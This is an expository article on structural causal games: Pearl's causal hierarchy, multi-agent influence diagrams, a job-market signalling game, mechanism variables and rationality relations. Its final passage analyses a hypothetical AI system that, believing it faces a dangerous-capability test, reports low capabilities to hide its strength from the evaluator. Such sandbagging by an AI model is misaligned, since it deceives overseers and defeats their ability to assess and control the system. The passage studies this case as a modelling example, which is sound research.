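# Structural Causal Games: Interventions and Counterfactuals Among Strategic Agents

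## Causal models, games and the example used throughout

A structural causal game is a mathematical model of a situation in which several decision-makers, or agents, affect one another's payoffs. It is drawn as a diagram whose arrows stand for causes. We can use it to work out what would happen if somebody changed a variable, a payoff or an agent's way of choosing, and what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) introduced the model in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* by combining game theory with the causal models that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the 1990s on.

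An example shows why it is useful to combine causal models and games. Suppose the state sends a worker to university, whether or not the worker would have chosen to go. Whether this makes the worker better off depends heavily on what employers know. An employer who hasn't heard of the scheme will still read the degree as a sign of the sort of person who chooses to study, while one who has heard of it knows that this degree is not such a sign and may hire differently.

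An ordinary causal model cannot represent the employer's reaction to an intervention. The hiring rule is one of the model's mechanisms, and an intervention leaves every mechanism unchanged except those it replaces. Game theory can handle the reaction, since one can write down the new game and solve it. But a standard game does not specify which of its features the hiring rule responds to, or what it would mean to change a feature without the employer knowing.

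### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Predictions are about what we can infer about one variable from observing another. Interventions are about what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened if a variable had been different, given what actually happened. Each level requires a richer model than the one before it.

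*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which the three levels of the hierarchy produce quite different numbers. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. 95% of the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of those without it. Patients who take the drug survive if they are resistant and die if they are not. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

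For predictions a Bayesian network is enough. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops, in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its "parents", the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any full combination of values. Write r for resistance, z for blood pressure, x for the drug and y for survival:

P(r, z, x, y) = P(r) · P(z | r) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, r)

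This product gives a survival rate of 74% among patients who took the drug and 32% among those who did not, which makes the drug look very effective.

To find out what the drug does, one needs a causal Bayesian network, in which the arrows run from cause to effect. A plain Bayesian network does not have to meet that condition. With two variables, P(a) · P(b | a) and P(b) · P(a | b) are the same distribution, so the data fit an arrow in either direction, and yet only one direction gives the right answer about what happens when somebody changes a. Pearl's notation for such a change is the do-operator. Writing do(X = 1) for "give everyone the drug", the rule is to strike out the factor that used to determine X, put X = 1 wherever else x appears, and leave the other factors alone:

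P(r, z, y | do(X = 1)) = P(r) · P(z | r) · P(y | X = 1, r)

The term for the doctors' prescribing habit, P(x | z), drops out. If everyone gets the drug, survival equals the share of resistant patients, 25%. If nobody gets it, survival is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40%, so the drug lowers survival on average. It looked good because doctors gave it mostly to people with high blood pressure, all of whom were resistant anyway.

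Fixing a variable at one value is a hard intervention. A soft intervention replaces the variable's factor with a new one, as when a coin toss decides who gets the drug in a randomised trial.

Counterfactual questions require a still more detailed model. Suppose a patient did not get the drug and died, and we want to know whether the drug would have saved her. The 25% figure is for a patient picked at random, but we also know that this patient died without the drug. To use that information, we need a structural causal model, which puts all chance into exogenous variables representing background conditions outside the model. Every other variable is a deterministic function of its parents and its own exogenous variable. The calculation then has three steps.

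1. Abduction: update the probabilities of the exogenous variables in the light of what happened. Patients who went untreated and died make up 48.3% of the population, and those who were also resistant make up 1.05%. The chance that this patient was resistant therefore falls from 25% to about 2.2%.
2. Action: apply the intervention. The function for the drug becomes the constant "given".
3. Prediction: run the altered model with the updated probabilities. Treated patients survive only if they are resistant, so the answer is 2.2%.

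The deterministic functions are an extra requirement, and experiments do not determine them. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure exactly the patients who would have stayed ill and harm exactly those who would have got better. Every trial would give the same results in both cases, and the causal Bayesian network would be the same too. But for an untreated patient who stayed ill, the probability that the drug would have cured her is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The practical obstacle, as Pearl points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), is that nobody can go back and withhold a drug from the people who took it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one level almost always leave questions at the levels above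 unsettled.

Some people conclude that counterfactuals, the top level, are of little use in practice. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025), a review of work joining causality to game theory, leaves them out for roughly that reason. The objection is fair when nobody can defend a choice of functions, but it is weaker when the rules of the situation fix most of the functions, as they do in many games.

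### Games as diagrams

The doctors in the medical example make no choices in the model, because their habit is a table of probabilities like any other. In a game, agents choose some of the tables to pursue their goals.

An agent's decision rule gives the probability of each action for everything the agent might observe at one decision. All of an agent's decision rules together are its policy, and a policy profile has one policy for every agent. A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest expected payoff available against the policies the others are following. If every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, the profile is a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, write π for the profile, πⁱ for the policy of agent i and π⁻ⁱ for everyone else's. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every other policy ρ that i could adopt,

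E[payoff of i under (πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ)] ≥ E[payoff of i under (ρ, π⁻ⁱ)]

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, but two agents might both gain by changing theirs together. A game may have several equilibria, and the definition provides no basis for choosing among them.

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended Bayesian networks to this setting. A multi-agent influence diagram has three kinds of node: chance, decision and payoff. Chance nodes have probability tables. Each decision node belongs to an agent and has no table until that agent picks a decision rule. Each agent receives the sum of the values of its payoff nodes. Arrows into a chance or payoff node show what it depends on. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when choosing, so if a variable has no arrow into the decision, the agent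 cannot see it. Once every decision has a decision rule, the diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network, and we can compute expected payoffs and check for equilibrium.

Koller and Milch wanted to compute equilibria faster. A game is usually drawn as a tree that branches at every move, so it grows exponentially. In one of their test cases, 34 landowners along a road each decide what to build after seeing what stands just to the north. The tree for this game would have 3⁶⁸ end points, but an algorithm that exploited the diagram found an equilibrium in under an hour and a half. This use of the diagram doesn't require the arrows between chance variables to stand for causes, but a causal game does.

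In games, as in medicine, observing an action and forcing it can lead to different predictions. Vonk and colleagues describe a state whose forces are equally likely to be strong or weak. It sends a rival either an explicit threat or a vague one. In one equilibrium, the state is explicit only when it is strong, and the rival attacks only when the state is weak. Someone who observes an explicit threat should therefore expect the state to get a payoff of 1. If allies force the state to be explicit regardless of its strength, and the rival keeps the same strategy, the expected payoff is 0, because half the time the state is weak and the rival attacks.

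### The job market

The running example in Hammond and colleagues is a small game based on Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which treated education as a signal to employers. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability 1/2 each. The worker knows their own temperament and decides whether to go to university. A firm then sees the worker's education, but not their temperament, and decides whether to hire them.

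The worker gains 5 from being hired. Studying lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard-working worker and −2 for hiring a lazy one. It gets −1 for turning away a hard-working worker and 0 for turning away a lazy one. The firm's payoff does not depend on education, so a degree matters to the firm only as evidence of whether the worker is hard-working.

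| Worker | Firm hires (worker, firm) | Firm rejects (worker, firm) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The game's diagram has five nodes: temperament, the two decisions and the two payoffs. Temperament is a chance node with an arrow into the worker's decision, which has an arrow into the firm's decision. The worker's payoff depends on temperament and both decisions, while the firm's payoff depends on temperament and its own decision. There is no arrow from temperament to the firm's decision, so the firm chooses without observing temperament.

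Hammond and colleagues list three families of Nash equilibria:

| Equilibria | Worker's rule | Chance that the firm hires a graduate | Chance that it hires a non-graduate | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | Never go | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Some study | Lazy: never go. Hard-working: go with probability 1/2 | 1 | 4/5 | 4 |
| Everybody studies | Always go | 1 | Anything from 0 to 3/5 | 7/2 |

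To derive them, we start with the firm. Let m be the probability that the worker is hard-working, given the education the firm sees. The firm's expected payoff is 3m − 2(1 − m) = 5m − 2 from hiring and −m from rejecting. Hiring is better when m is above 1/3, rejecting is better when m is below 1/3, and the firm is indifferent at 1/3. A firm that learns nothing from education has m = 1/2 and hires.

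Let a be the chance that the firm hires a graduate and b the chance that it hires a non-graduate. A hard-working worker does better by going to university if 5a − 1 is more than 5b, that is, if a − b exceeds 1/5. For a lazy worker, a − b has to exceed 2/5. So if going is at least as good as not going for a lazy worker, every hard-working worker goes.

If nobody studies, non-graduates are an even mix and the firm hires them all. The worker gets 5 without studying and could get at most 4 with a degree. The firm never meets a graduate, so its payoff is the same whatever the probability with which it would hire one. The table therefore lists a family of equilibria for this case.

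If every worker goes to university, graduates are an even mix of hard-working and lazy workers, and the firm hires them all. Hard workers get a payoff of 4 and lazy workers get 3, an average of 7/2. Lazy workers are willing to go only if they would do no better without a degree, which requires 5b ≤ 3, or b ≤ 3/5. The firm never meets a non-graduate in this case, so the Nash condition doesn't require its treatment of them to be optimal. If the firm believed a non-graduate was an average worker, it would want to hire them. It would willingly reject one only if it took skipping university as a sign of laziness.

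The mixed case takes a little more work. Suppose the lazy stay away and a fraction s of hard workers go. Every graduate is then hard-working, so the firm hires graduates for certain and a = 1. A hard worker who randomises must find both options equally good:

5 × 1 − 1 = 5b, so b = 4/5

The firm in turn will randomise over non-graduates only if it is indifferent about them, which requires m = 1/3. Among non-graduates, hard workers number (1 − s)/2 and lazy ones 1/2, as shares of the whole population, so

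m = (1 − s)/(2 − s) = 1/3, and hence s = 1/2

Each side randomises with the probabilities that make the other side indifferent. Hard workers get 4 whether they study or stay away. Lazy workers get 5 × 4/5 = 4 by staying away and would get 3 by studying, so they stay away.

The game has no equilibrium in which the hard-working study and the lazy do not, so that the firm can tell them apart by their degrees. In that case, the firm would reject every non-graduate, and the lazy would get 0 without a degree but 3 with one, since the job is worth 5 and university lowers their payoff by only 2. There is also no equilibrium in which the lazy randomise. If they did, every hard worker would study and the firm would hire all graduates and no one else, so the lazy would strictly prefer to study.

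The firm's expected payoff is 1/2 in all of these equilibria, so it is indifferent between them. The worker's expected payoff varies across them by as much as 3/2, the average cost of a degree.

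## What makes a game causal

To see which arrows a causal game allows, suppose the firm in the job market game can also see a worker's school grade. Good grades go to 80% of hard-working workers and 40% of lazy ones. The natural arrow runs from temperament to grade, but we could also draw it from grade to temperament and use Bayes' rule to work out the new probability tables. These would say that 60% of workers have good grades, and that 2/3 of workers with good grades are hard-working, compared with 1/4 of workers without them.

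The two diagrams give the same probabilities and payoffs whatever policies the worker and the firm follow, so they have the same equilibria. But their predictions differ if schools start giving everyone a good grade. Half of all workers are still hard-working in the first diagram, while the share rises to 2/3 in the second, as if the grade had changed people's characters. Both are valid multi-agent influence diagrams, but only the first is a causal game.

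### The two definitions

Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever decision rules the agents adopt. The arrows must therefore predict the result of every possible intervention, under every policy profile. Suppose somebody fixes a set of variables Y at the values y. Every variable V outside that set must then satisfy

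P(v | parents of V, do(Y = y)) = P(v | parents of V)

for any values of its parents that are compatible with the intervention. In other words, each table has to remain correct when someone interferes elsewhere in the game. The reversed diagram fails this test. Its table for temperament puts the share of hard workers among people with good grades at 2/3, but once schools give everyone a good grade the true share is 1/2.

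An ordinary influence diagram already meets part of this demand. An agent who adopts a new decision rule is in effect intervening on its own decision, and the other tables must stay the same when it does. Hammond and colleagues therefore place influence diagrams slightly above the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy. But influence diagrams don't meet the demand for arrows between variables that nobody chooses, such as temperament and grades.

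The tables for chance and payoffs must also stay the same under all policies. Suppose universities charged more whenever they expected workers to want a degree. The cost of studying would then depend on the worker's policy as well as on whether the worker went to university. The five-node diagram would be wrong, and we would have to add the university as a third agent that sets a fee.

In a structural causal game, each ordinary variable must also have its own exogenous variable. Whenever the agents adopt deterministic decision rules, the game must become a structural causal model in which all randomness comes from the exogenous variables. Hammond and colleagues assume that these variables are independent of one another, which rules out unobserved common causes.

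In the job market example, the exogenous variable for temperament is the 50/50 draw that makes a worker hard-working or lazy. The payoffs need no exogenous variables because temperament and the two decisions determine them. The decisions do need them, since agents may randomise. In the equilibrium where some workers study, a hard worker goes to university with probability 1/2. The structural version treats this coin toss as an exogenous variable and makes the worker's choice a function of temperament and the toss. Infinitely many functions would produce the probability of 1/2, so the modeller has to pick one.

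A structural causal game requires more knowledge than a plain causal game, but it can answer counterfactual questions. It can also separate the effects one variable has on another through different paths. For example, it can show how much of a degree's effect on the worker's payoff comes through hiring and how much through the burden of studying. A modeller who needs neither ability is better off with a plain causal game.

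### Nine related models

Causal games and structural causal games complete a grid of nine models, which Hammond and colleagues arrange by causal level and number of agents:

| Level | No agent | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Bayesian network | Influence diagram | Multi-agent influence diagram |
| Intervention | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram | Causal game |
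| Counterfactual | Structural causal model | Structural causal influence model | Structural causal game |

Each step down the grid adds a requirement, so every structural causal game is also a causal game, and every causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram. Results about models higher in the grid therefore also hold for the models below them. For instance, Koller and Milch's method for finding equilibria works on a causal game without changes. The columns differ in the number of players, so an influence diagram is a game with one player and a Bayesian network is a game with none.

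Fox's doctoral thesis on these models, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (2024), gives a job market question for each level. The first is whether having a degree is correlated with being hired. The second is how well off a worker would be if forced to go to university. The third is whether the firm would have hired a lazy worker who didn't go to university if that worker had gone.

Moving across the grid changes what we can ask about decisions. With no agents, every probability table is given. With one agent, we can ask which policy is best. With several, we have to look for equilibria. A causal game lets us combine questions about equilibria with questions about interventions. For example, we can ask whether setting a variable to a certain value would raise an agent's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium. An influence diagram for several agents can't answer this because it doesn't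 model interventions, and a causal Bayesian network can't because it has no equilibria.

To represent how agents respond to such a change, we have to add mechanism variables, which we can do for any of the nine models.

### Comparison with game trees

In a game tree, each node branches on a chance event or an agent's decision, and every path ends in a payoff for each agent. The job market tree splits on temperament, then education, then hiring, which gives eight end points. Nodes that an agent cannot tell apart form an information set. The firm has four nodes but only two information sets, one for graduates and one for non-graduates.

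Hammond and colleagues give procedures for converting a diagram into a tree and a tree into a diagram, and prove that both preserve the Nash equilibria. A modeller who only wants the equilibria can therefore use either representation.

Trees can represent some interventions too. We first work out which nodes belong to the same variable, then change the probabilities on their branches. In the job market tree, a hard worker and a lazy worker choose at separate nodes, and the tree doesn't record that both choices are about education. Hammond and colleagues add this information by grouping nodes into "intervention sets". To force the worker to go to university, we put probability 1 on the university branch at both nodes. This gives the correct result if the branches reflect causes.

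A game tree has to put all events in a single order, even events that have no effect on each other. Suppose the firm's budget is a matter of chance and the tree places it after the worker's choice about education. If a government decides to send workers to university only when firms can afford to hire, we can show this in a causal diagram by adding an arrow from budget to education. In the tree, the probabilities at a node can depend only on earlier events, so we would have to redraw it with the budget first.

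Some variables also have no value on some paths through the game tree. If the firm interviews only graduates, for example, there is no interview on paths where the worker doesn't go to university, so we can't use the tree to determine how well workers interview in general.

Counterfactuals are harder still, because two trees for the same game can give different answers even when they assign the same probabilities to everything that can actually happen. Hammond and colleagues describe a procedure from earlier work on probability trees. It updates the tree on what happened, applies the intervention, and then restores the original probabilities on all branches after the intervention. Suppose a gambler calls heads on a fair coin without seeing it, and loses because it lands tails. If the tree puts the toss before the call, the coin still shows tails after the intervention, so calling tails would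 certainly have won. If the tree puts the call first, the procedure restores the coin's original probabilities, so calling tails would have won with probability 1/2.

Most people would say that the gambler would have won, since the call has no influence on the coin. A tree can give this answer in either case if all chance events go at the top and the agents' strategies are deterministic functions of them. But the same requirement turns a causal game into a structural one.

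Diagrams also make it easier to find subgames, which are parts of a game that we can solve separately, and we can use these to identify empty threats. Hammond and colleagues change the job market example so that the firm cares whether the worker studied but not about the worker's temperament. Suppose the firm profits from hiring graduates but threatens to reject them, so nobody studies. In the diagram, the firm's response to a graduate is a separate subgame, in which rejection is a mistake. The tree has no such subgame, because the firm's information set for graduates includes both hard-working and lazy ones, which are on separate branches.

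Trees work better than diagrams when play is asymmetric. If one move ends the game at once and another leads to a long negotiation, the difference is obvious in a tree. A diagram has the same nodes whatever happens, and many combinations of their values are irrelevant. Trees are also more natural when dependencies differ between branches. Suppose a coin decides which of two firms announces its wages first, and the other firm sees the announcement before choosing. On each branch of a tree, one firm moves after the other. The obvious diagram would need an arrow from each firm's decision to the other's, forming a loop, which isn't allowed. Hammond and colleagues add that game theorists have studied trees for much longer, so unusual refinements of Nash equilibrium are more likely to have been worked out for them.

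### Precursors and rivals

Hammond and colleagues see Heckerman and Shachter's *A Decision-based View of Causality* (1994) as a precursor of their work. It proposed to unify causal modelling and decision analysis using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have a single decision-maker, so the best policy is the one that maximises expected payoff, and finding it requires no theory of how opponents will behave.

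The term "causal game" also has an earlier and quite different meaning. For Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, it is a game whose players act simultaneously and do not know which causal model connects their actions to the outcomes. They start with one player, who has a probability P(g) for each candidate model g. The expected payoff of action a is then

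Σ_c u(c) · Σ_g P(g) · P_g(c | do(a))

where c runs over the possible outcomes and u(c) is the player's payoff from each. Suppose a company's sales have always been high when it advertised. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the advertising raised sales, in which case another campaign would earn 10. Otherwise both merely followed the season, and a campaign would lose 5. The expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so the company should advertise. With several players, each does this sum using its own beliefs and taking the others' actions as given. The actions form a causal Nash equilibrium if no player could expect to do better by switching.

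Hammond and colleagues consider this setting simpler and more restricted than their own. For example, it can't represent a firm that reads a worker's degree before deciding. But it allows players to hold different beliefs about what causes what, whereas Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the game's tables. One could add a chance variable for which model is true, but the players would still have to agree on its probabilities.

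*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) builds a game from a structural causal model. It assigns some of the model's variables to agents, and an agent's move is an intervention that sets its variable. Agents whose variables come earlier in the causal order move first. The result is a "causal concurrent game structure", a tree of states in which each end point matches the original model after a particular set of interventions.

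One example is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. There is an obstacle ahead and the driver is distracted. If all three follow the model's equations, the driver keeps going, the detector sends a signal, the assistant brakes and there is no collision. In the game, the driver and the detector move first, leading to four possible states, and then the assistant moves, leading to eight. If the detector stays silent and the others follow their equations, the car crashes. The signal is therefore a "but-for" cause of the safe outcome, meaning the outcome would have been different without it.

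Kerkhove and colleagues prove that this connection holds in general. If a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome, then the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, provided everyone else followed the equations. They also state the converse, but it needs a qualification. The detector and the assistant can jointly bring about a crash, but because either could have done so alone, their joint action is not a cause under the paper's definition, which excludes superfluous members.

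This allows a comparison of two accounts of responsibility, one based on what a group caused and the other on what it could have prevented. The structures contain no payoffs and no assumption that agents are rational, and neither account requires these. The structures are also deterministic, and each covers only one setting of the background conditions. The job market would need one structure for a hard-working worker and another for a lazy one. The firm cannot tell the two workers apart, but nothing would require it to treat them the same way in both structures.

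Hammond and colleagues consider White and Chalak's settable system the closest model to their own. It splits each variable that someone could intervene on into a "response", which the rest of the system determines, and a "setting", which feeds into other variables. This lets it represent loops, such as two agents who adjust to each other. According to Hammond and colleagues, a settable system also specifies the algorithm agents use to choose their actions and the procedure that selects one equilibrium when there are several.

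A settable system has to specify how the agents arrive at one equilibrium, which suits the study of a particular learning process. In the job market example, it would therefore give a single figure for the worker's expected payoff. A causal game without that information allows three values: 5, 4 and 7/2.

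## How agents' policies depend on the game and on each other

In the job market game, a firm that learns nothing from education hires everyone, because half of all workers are hard-working and hiring benefits the firm whenever that share is above 1/3. If only a quarter were hard-working, the firm would reject everyone. Its hiring rule also depends on which workers study. When only hard workers study, it should hire graduates and reject the rest, but when nobody studies, it should hire people without degrees.

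The five-node diagram doesn't show how agents' policies depend on the game or on each other. The arrows into the firm's decision show only what the firm observes about the individual worker. The proportion of hard workers in the population is an entry in a probability table, and neither it nor the worker's policy has a node. To trace how an intervention changes agents' policies, we need to add these dependencies to the model.

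### Mechanism variables

Hammond and colleagues add a second layer to the diagram. Each of the original variables, which they call object-level variables, gets a mechanism variable. Its value is the decision rule, probability table or payoff table that governs the original variable. The job market's "mechanised graph" takes four steps to build:

1. Draw the original diagram, with its five nodes and seven arrows.
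2. Add five mechanism variables, each with an arrow into its own object-level variable. They are the share of hard workers, the worker's decision rule, the firm's hiring rule and the two payoff tables.
3. Draw an arrow into each decision rule from every other mechanism that the agent might take into account. Each of the two rules could respond to four mechanisms, so there are eight possible arrows.
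4. Remove the arrows from mechanisms that make no difference. If both agents play best responses, two arrows go and six remain.

| Mechanism | Arrow into the worker's rule? | Arrow into the firm's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard workers | Yes | Yes |
| Worker's payoff table | Yes | No |
| Firm's payoff table | No | Yes |
| Worker's decision rule | – | Yes |
| Firm's hiring rule | Yes | – |

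No arrows lead into the share of hard workers or the payoff tables, because the game's description sets their values. The new layer shows what the policies depend on, and it doesn't change how the game plays out under given policies.

### Rationality relations

The arrows show which mechanisms a decision rule responds to. A mechanised game also has a rationality relation for each decision, which specifies the decision rules the agent might adopt given the values of those mechanisms. The relation must allow at least one rule in every case, and it may allow many.

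The most common choice is the best-response relation. Let agent i make decision D, let θ stand for the game's probability and payoff tables, and let π₋D stand for the decision rules at all other decisions. The relation allows a rule π_D if, for every other rule ρ that i could use at D,

E[payoff of i under (π_D, π₋D), given θ] ≥ E[payoff of i under (ρ, π₋D), given θ]

We can write the relation out for the firm. Hiring a hard worker instead of rejecting them gains the firm 4, and hiring a lazy one loses it 2. Let p be the share of hard workers, h the probability that a hard worker goes to university and l the probability that a lazy one does. The firm's best response to graduates is then to hire if

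4 · p · h > 2 · (1 − p) · l

and to reject if the inequality runs the other way. If the two sides are equal, any probability of hiring is a best response. For non-graduates, replace h and l with 1 − h and 1 − l.

Structural causal games use a relation instead of a function because responses can tie, and a function would have to pick one. Suppose it picked "hire" whenever the firm was indifferent. When everybody studies, both sides of the inequality for non-graduates are 0, so the firm would hire any non-graduate. Lazy workers would then skip university, and the equilibrium in which everybody studies would disappear. The equilibrium in which some workers study would also disappear, since it requires the firm to hire exactly 4/5 of non-graduates. This arbitrary tie-breaking rule would make the game seem to have only one equilibrium, in which nobody studies.

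A policy profile that satisfies every agent's relation is a rational outcome. A game may have several rational outcomes or none. If agents play best responses and each makes one decision, as in the job market example, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria.

This can fail when an agent has several decisions, because the relation considers changes to only one decision rule at a time. For example, a person might choose left or right twice, remembering the first choice when making the second. Two lefts give a payoff of 2, two rights give 1, and a mixture gives 0. One possible policy is to go right first, then right again whatever the first choice was. Changing only the first choice lowers the payoff to 0. Changing only the second rule can't help, because right is the best choice after right, and the person never has to choose after left. Both rules are best responses, so the policy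 is a rational outcome. But it is not a Nash equilibrium, since the person could get 2 by changing both rules together.

Subgame perfection removes this policy. It requires a decision rule to be a best response in every subgame that contains the decision, including subgames that play never reaches. The person must therefore plan to go left after left, which makes left the best first choice. Hammond and colleagues write this requirement as a rationality relation and prove that its rational outcomes are the game's subgame perfect equilibria if agents have "sufficient recall". Roughly, this means we can order each agent's decisions so that we can solve them one at a time, starting from the last. If the person forgot the first choice before making the second, we couldn't solve either decision without the other, and going right twice would again be a rational outcome.

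In the job market game, subgame perfection doesn't rule out any Nash equilibria, even those in which the firm threatens to reject non-graduates. The firm can't judge a graduate without knowing which workers study, so no smaller part of the game can be solved on its own.

The framework also allows weaker assumptions about rationality, such as that agents may use any rule whose expected payoff is within ε of the best. The equilibrium in which everybody studies normally requires the firm to hire at most 3/5 of non-graduates. With ε = 1/4, the limit rises to 7/10. At that limit, a lazy worker could gain 1/2 by skipping university, but only half of workers are lazy, so the expected gain is 1/4.

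A relation can even require an agent to choose at random or minimise its own payoff, though Hammond and colleagues concede that it would be hard to call such behaviour rational. This flexibility makes the framework general, but it also means that a mechanised game's predictions are only as good as the modeller's reasons for choosing the relation.

### Testing which mechanisms matter

A mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change the set of rules that the relation allows. In the job market, the firm's inequality involves the share of hard workers, the worker's decision rule and the firm's own payoffs, so these are relevant to the hiring rule. The worker's payoffs do not appear in the inequality, so there is no arrow from them to the hiring rule.

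For larger games, Hammond and colleagues give a test that needs only the original diagram. It uses d-separation, a standard method for reading independence off a graph. We look for paths between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path that runs through a common cause or an intermediate step is open unless we hold that variable fixed. A path where two arrows meet head to head is closed unless we hold fixed the variable where they meet or something it affects, because once we know the joint effect of two independent causes, learning about one gives us information about the other. For example, if a lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained.

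To test a mechanism under best response, start with the graph that has no arrows between mechanisms. The mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if there is an open path from it to either of these:

- a payoff of the agent that the decision can affect, when we hold fixed the decision and everything the agent observes when making it
- something the agent observes when making the decision, when we hold nothing fixed

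If the decision can't affect any of the agent's payoffs, every rule is equally good and no mechanism is relevant.

The arrow from the worker's decision rule to the firm's hiring rule stays because an open path connects the worker's rule to the firm's payoff. The path runs from the worker's rule to education, back to temperament, and then to the firm's payoff. Two arrows meet at education, which would block the path if the firm didn't observe education. What the firm can infer about temperament from a degree therefore depends on which workers choose to study.

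The arrow from the firm's payoff table to the worker's rule fails the test. Every path from the table passes through the firm's payoff, where arrows meet head to head. The worker doesn't observe this payoff and it affects no other variable, so all the paths are closed. The table matters to the worker only because it influences the firm's hiring rule, so a worker who knows the rule doesn't also need to know the table.

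Although workers know their own temperament, the share of hard workers is still relevant to the worker's rule, but only because it affects what the worker observes. If every worker were hard-working, the rule's instruction for lazy workers would never apply, so any such instruction would be a best response. If some workers are lazy, only a sensible instruction is a best response. Koller and Milch's earlier test for whether one decision rule matters to another corresponds to subgame perfection, which requires sensible choices even in situations that never arise. If we extend their test to the other mechanisms, the arrow from the share of hard workers to the worker's rule disappears.

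Fox proves that the test is sound, meaning that it never removes an arrow that matters. Write o for what the agent observes, d for its action and u for a payoff. The part of the agent's expected payoff that the decision can affect is a sum of terms of the form

P(u | d, o) · π_D(d | o) · P(o) · u

The agent chooses π_D, so other mechanisms can affect its best response only through P(u | d, o) and P(o). These correspond to the two kinds of path in the test. If all the paths are closed, both probabilities stay the same when the mechanism changes, and so does the set of best responses.

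The test is also complete, meaning that whenever it keeps an arrow, the mechanism matters in some game with the same diagram. Fox shows this for the paths to observations by constructing such a game. At first a signal always equals 1, so a policy that plans a bad action for a signal of 0 can still be a best response. When the mechanism changes so that 0 sometimes occurs, that policy is no longer a best response. Completeness is a claim about diagrams, however, and a game's particular numbers can still make a mechanism irrelevant. If the firm earned the same whatever it did, every hiring rule would always be a best response, even though the diagram might be the same.

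The same approach works for other rationality relations. One finds the probabilities that determine which rules the relation allows, then checks whether the mechanism can affect any of those probabilities.

### Mechanisms that are no longer independent

Causal models normally assume that mechanisms are independent, so we can change one without changing the others. Agents who respond to their situation violate this assumption. If the share of hard workers falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the firm may change its hiring rule, and workers may change theirs in response. Replacing only the table for temperament would then give the wrong prediction. Arrows between mechanisms are therefore a sign that something in the system adapts, and researchers use them to detect agents.

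The dependence affects ordinary predictions too. If we know the mechanisms and a worker's education, we learn nothing more about the worker's temperament from the firm's decision to hire, because the firm saw only the education. But if an outside observer doesn't know the share of hard workers, the decision to hire is evidence that the firm considers the share high, which makes it more likely that this worker is hard-working.

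The graph of mechanisms can also contain loops, which aren't allowed in ordinary causal diagrams. In the job market, the worker's and the firm's rules depend on each other. We therefore have to look for rules that are consistent with each other, as with simultaneous equations, rather than calculate them one after another from causes to effects. The loops are only among the mechanisms, so the original diagram still has none.

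### When agents do not know the game

Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the true probability and payoff tables. Suppose instead that the firm wrongly believes only a quarter of workers are hard-working, while workers assume that it knows the true share. Both sides expect the equilibrium in which nobody studies, so workers skip university and expect to be hired. But the firm thinks too few of them are hard-working and rejects them all. The workers get 0 instead of 5, and the firm gets −1/2 instead of 1/2. This is not an equilibrium of the real game, because the firm would do better to hire.

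The arrow from the share of hard workers to the hiring rule is also wrong in this case, because the firm responds to what it believes the share is. A change in the true share doesn't affect the hiring rule until the firm finds out about it.

Game theorists usually deal with such cases by assuming a common prior. All agents start with the same probabilities, so their beliefs can differ only if they observe different things, as *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) explains. We could then make the share of hard workers a chance variable and draw arrows from it to the agents who learn its value. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) points out that beliefs can still be arbitrarily far apart under a common prior if the observations differ enough. If we instead give each agent its own probabilities, we also have to decide whether to model agents' beliefs about each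 other's beliefs.

Some mistakes cannot be modelled with a common prior. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives the example of a human who tests an AI system for honesty. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports high or low capabilities, and the human, who can see the true level, decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

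The AI, however, is certain that this is a test for dangerous capabilities. It thinks the human sees only its report, and gets 1 for deploying a weak system and −5 for deploying a strong one. It also thinks the human shares this view. The two agents' beliefs can't come from a common prior. To match the AI's beliefs, the prior would have to give the true game a probability of zero, but the human is certain of that game.

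The true game has an equilibrium in which the AI is honest and the human deploys only honest systems. The game the AI imagines has one in which the AI always reports low capabilities and the human deploys any system that does so. If each side follows the equilibrium of the game it believes in, a highly capable AI hides its abilities and the human refuses to deploy it. This combination of policies is not a Nash equilibrium in either game.

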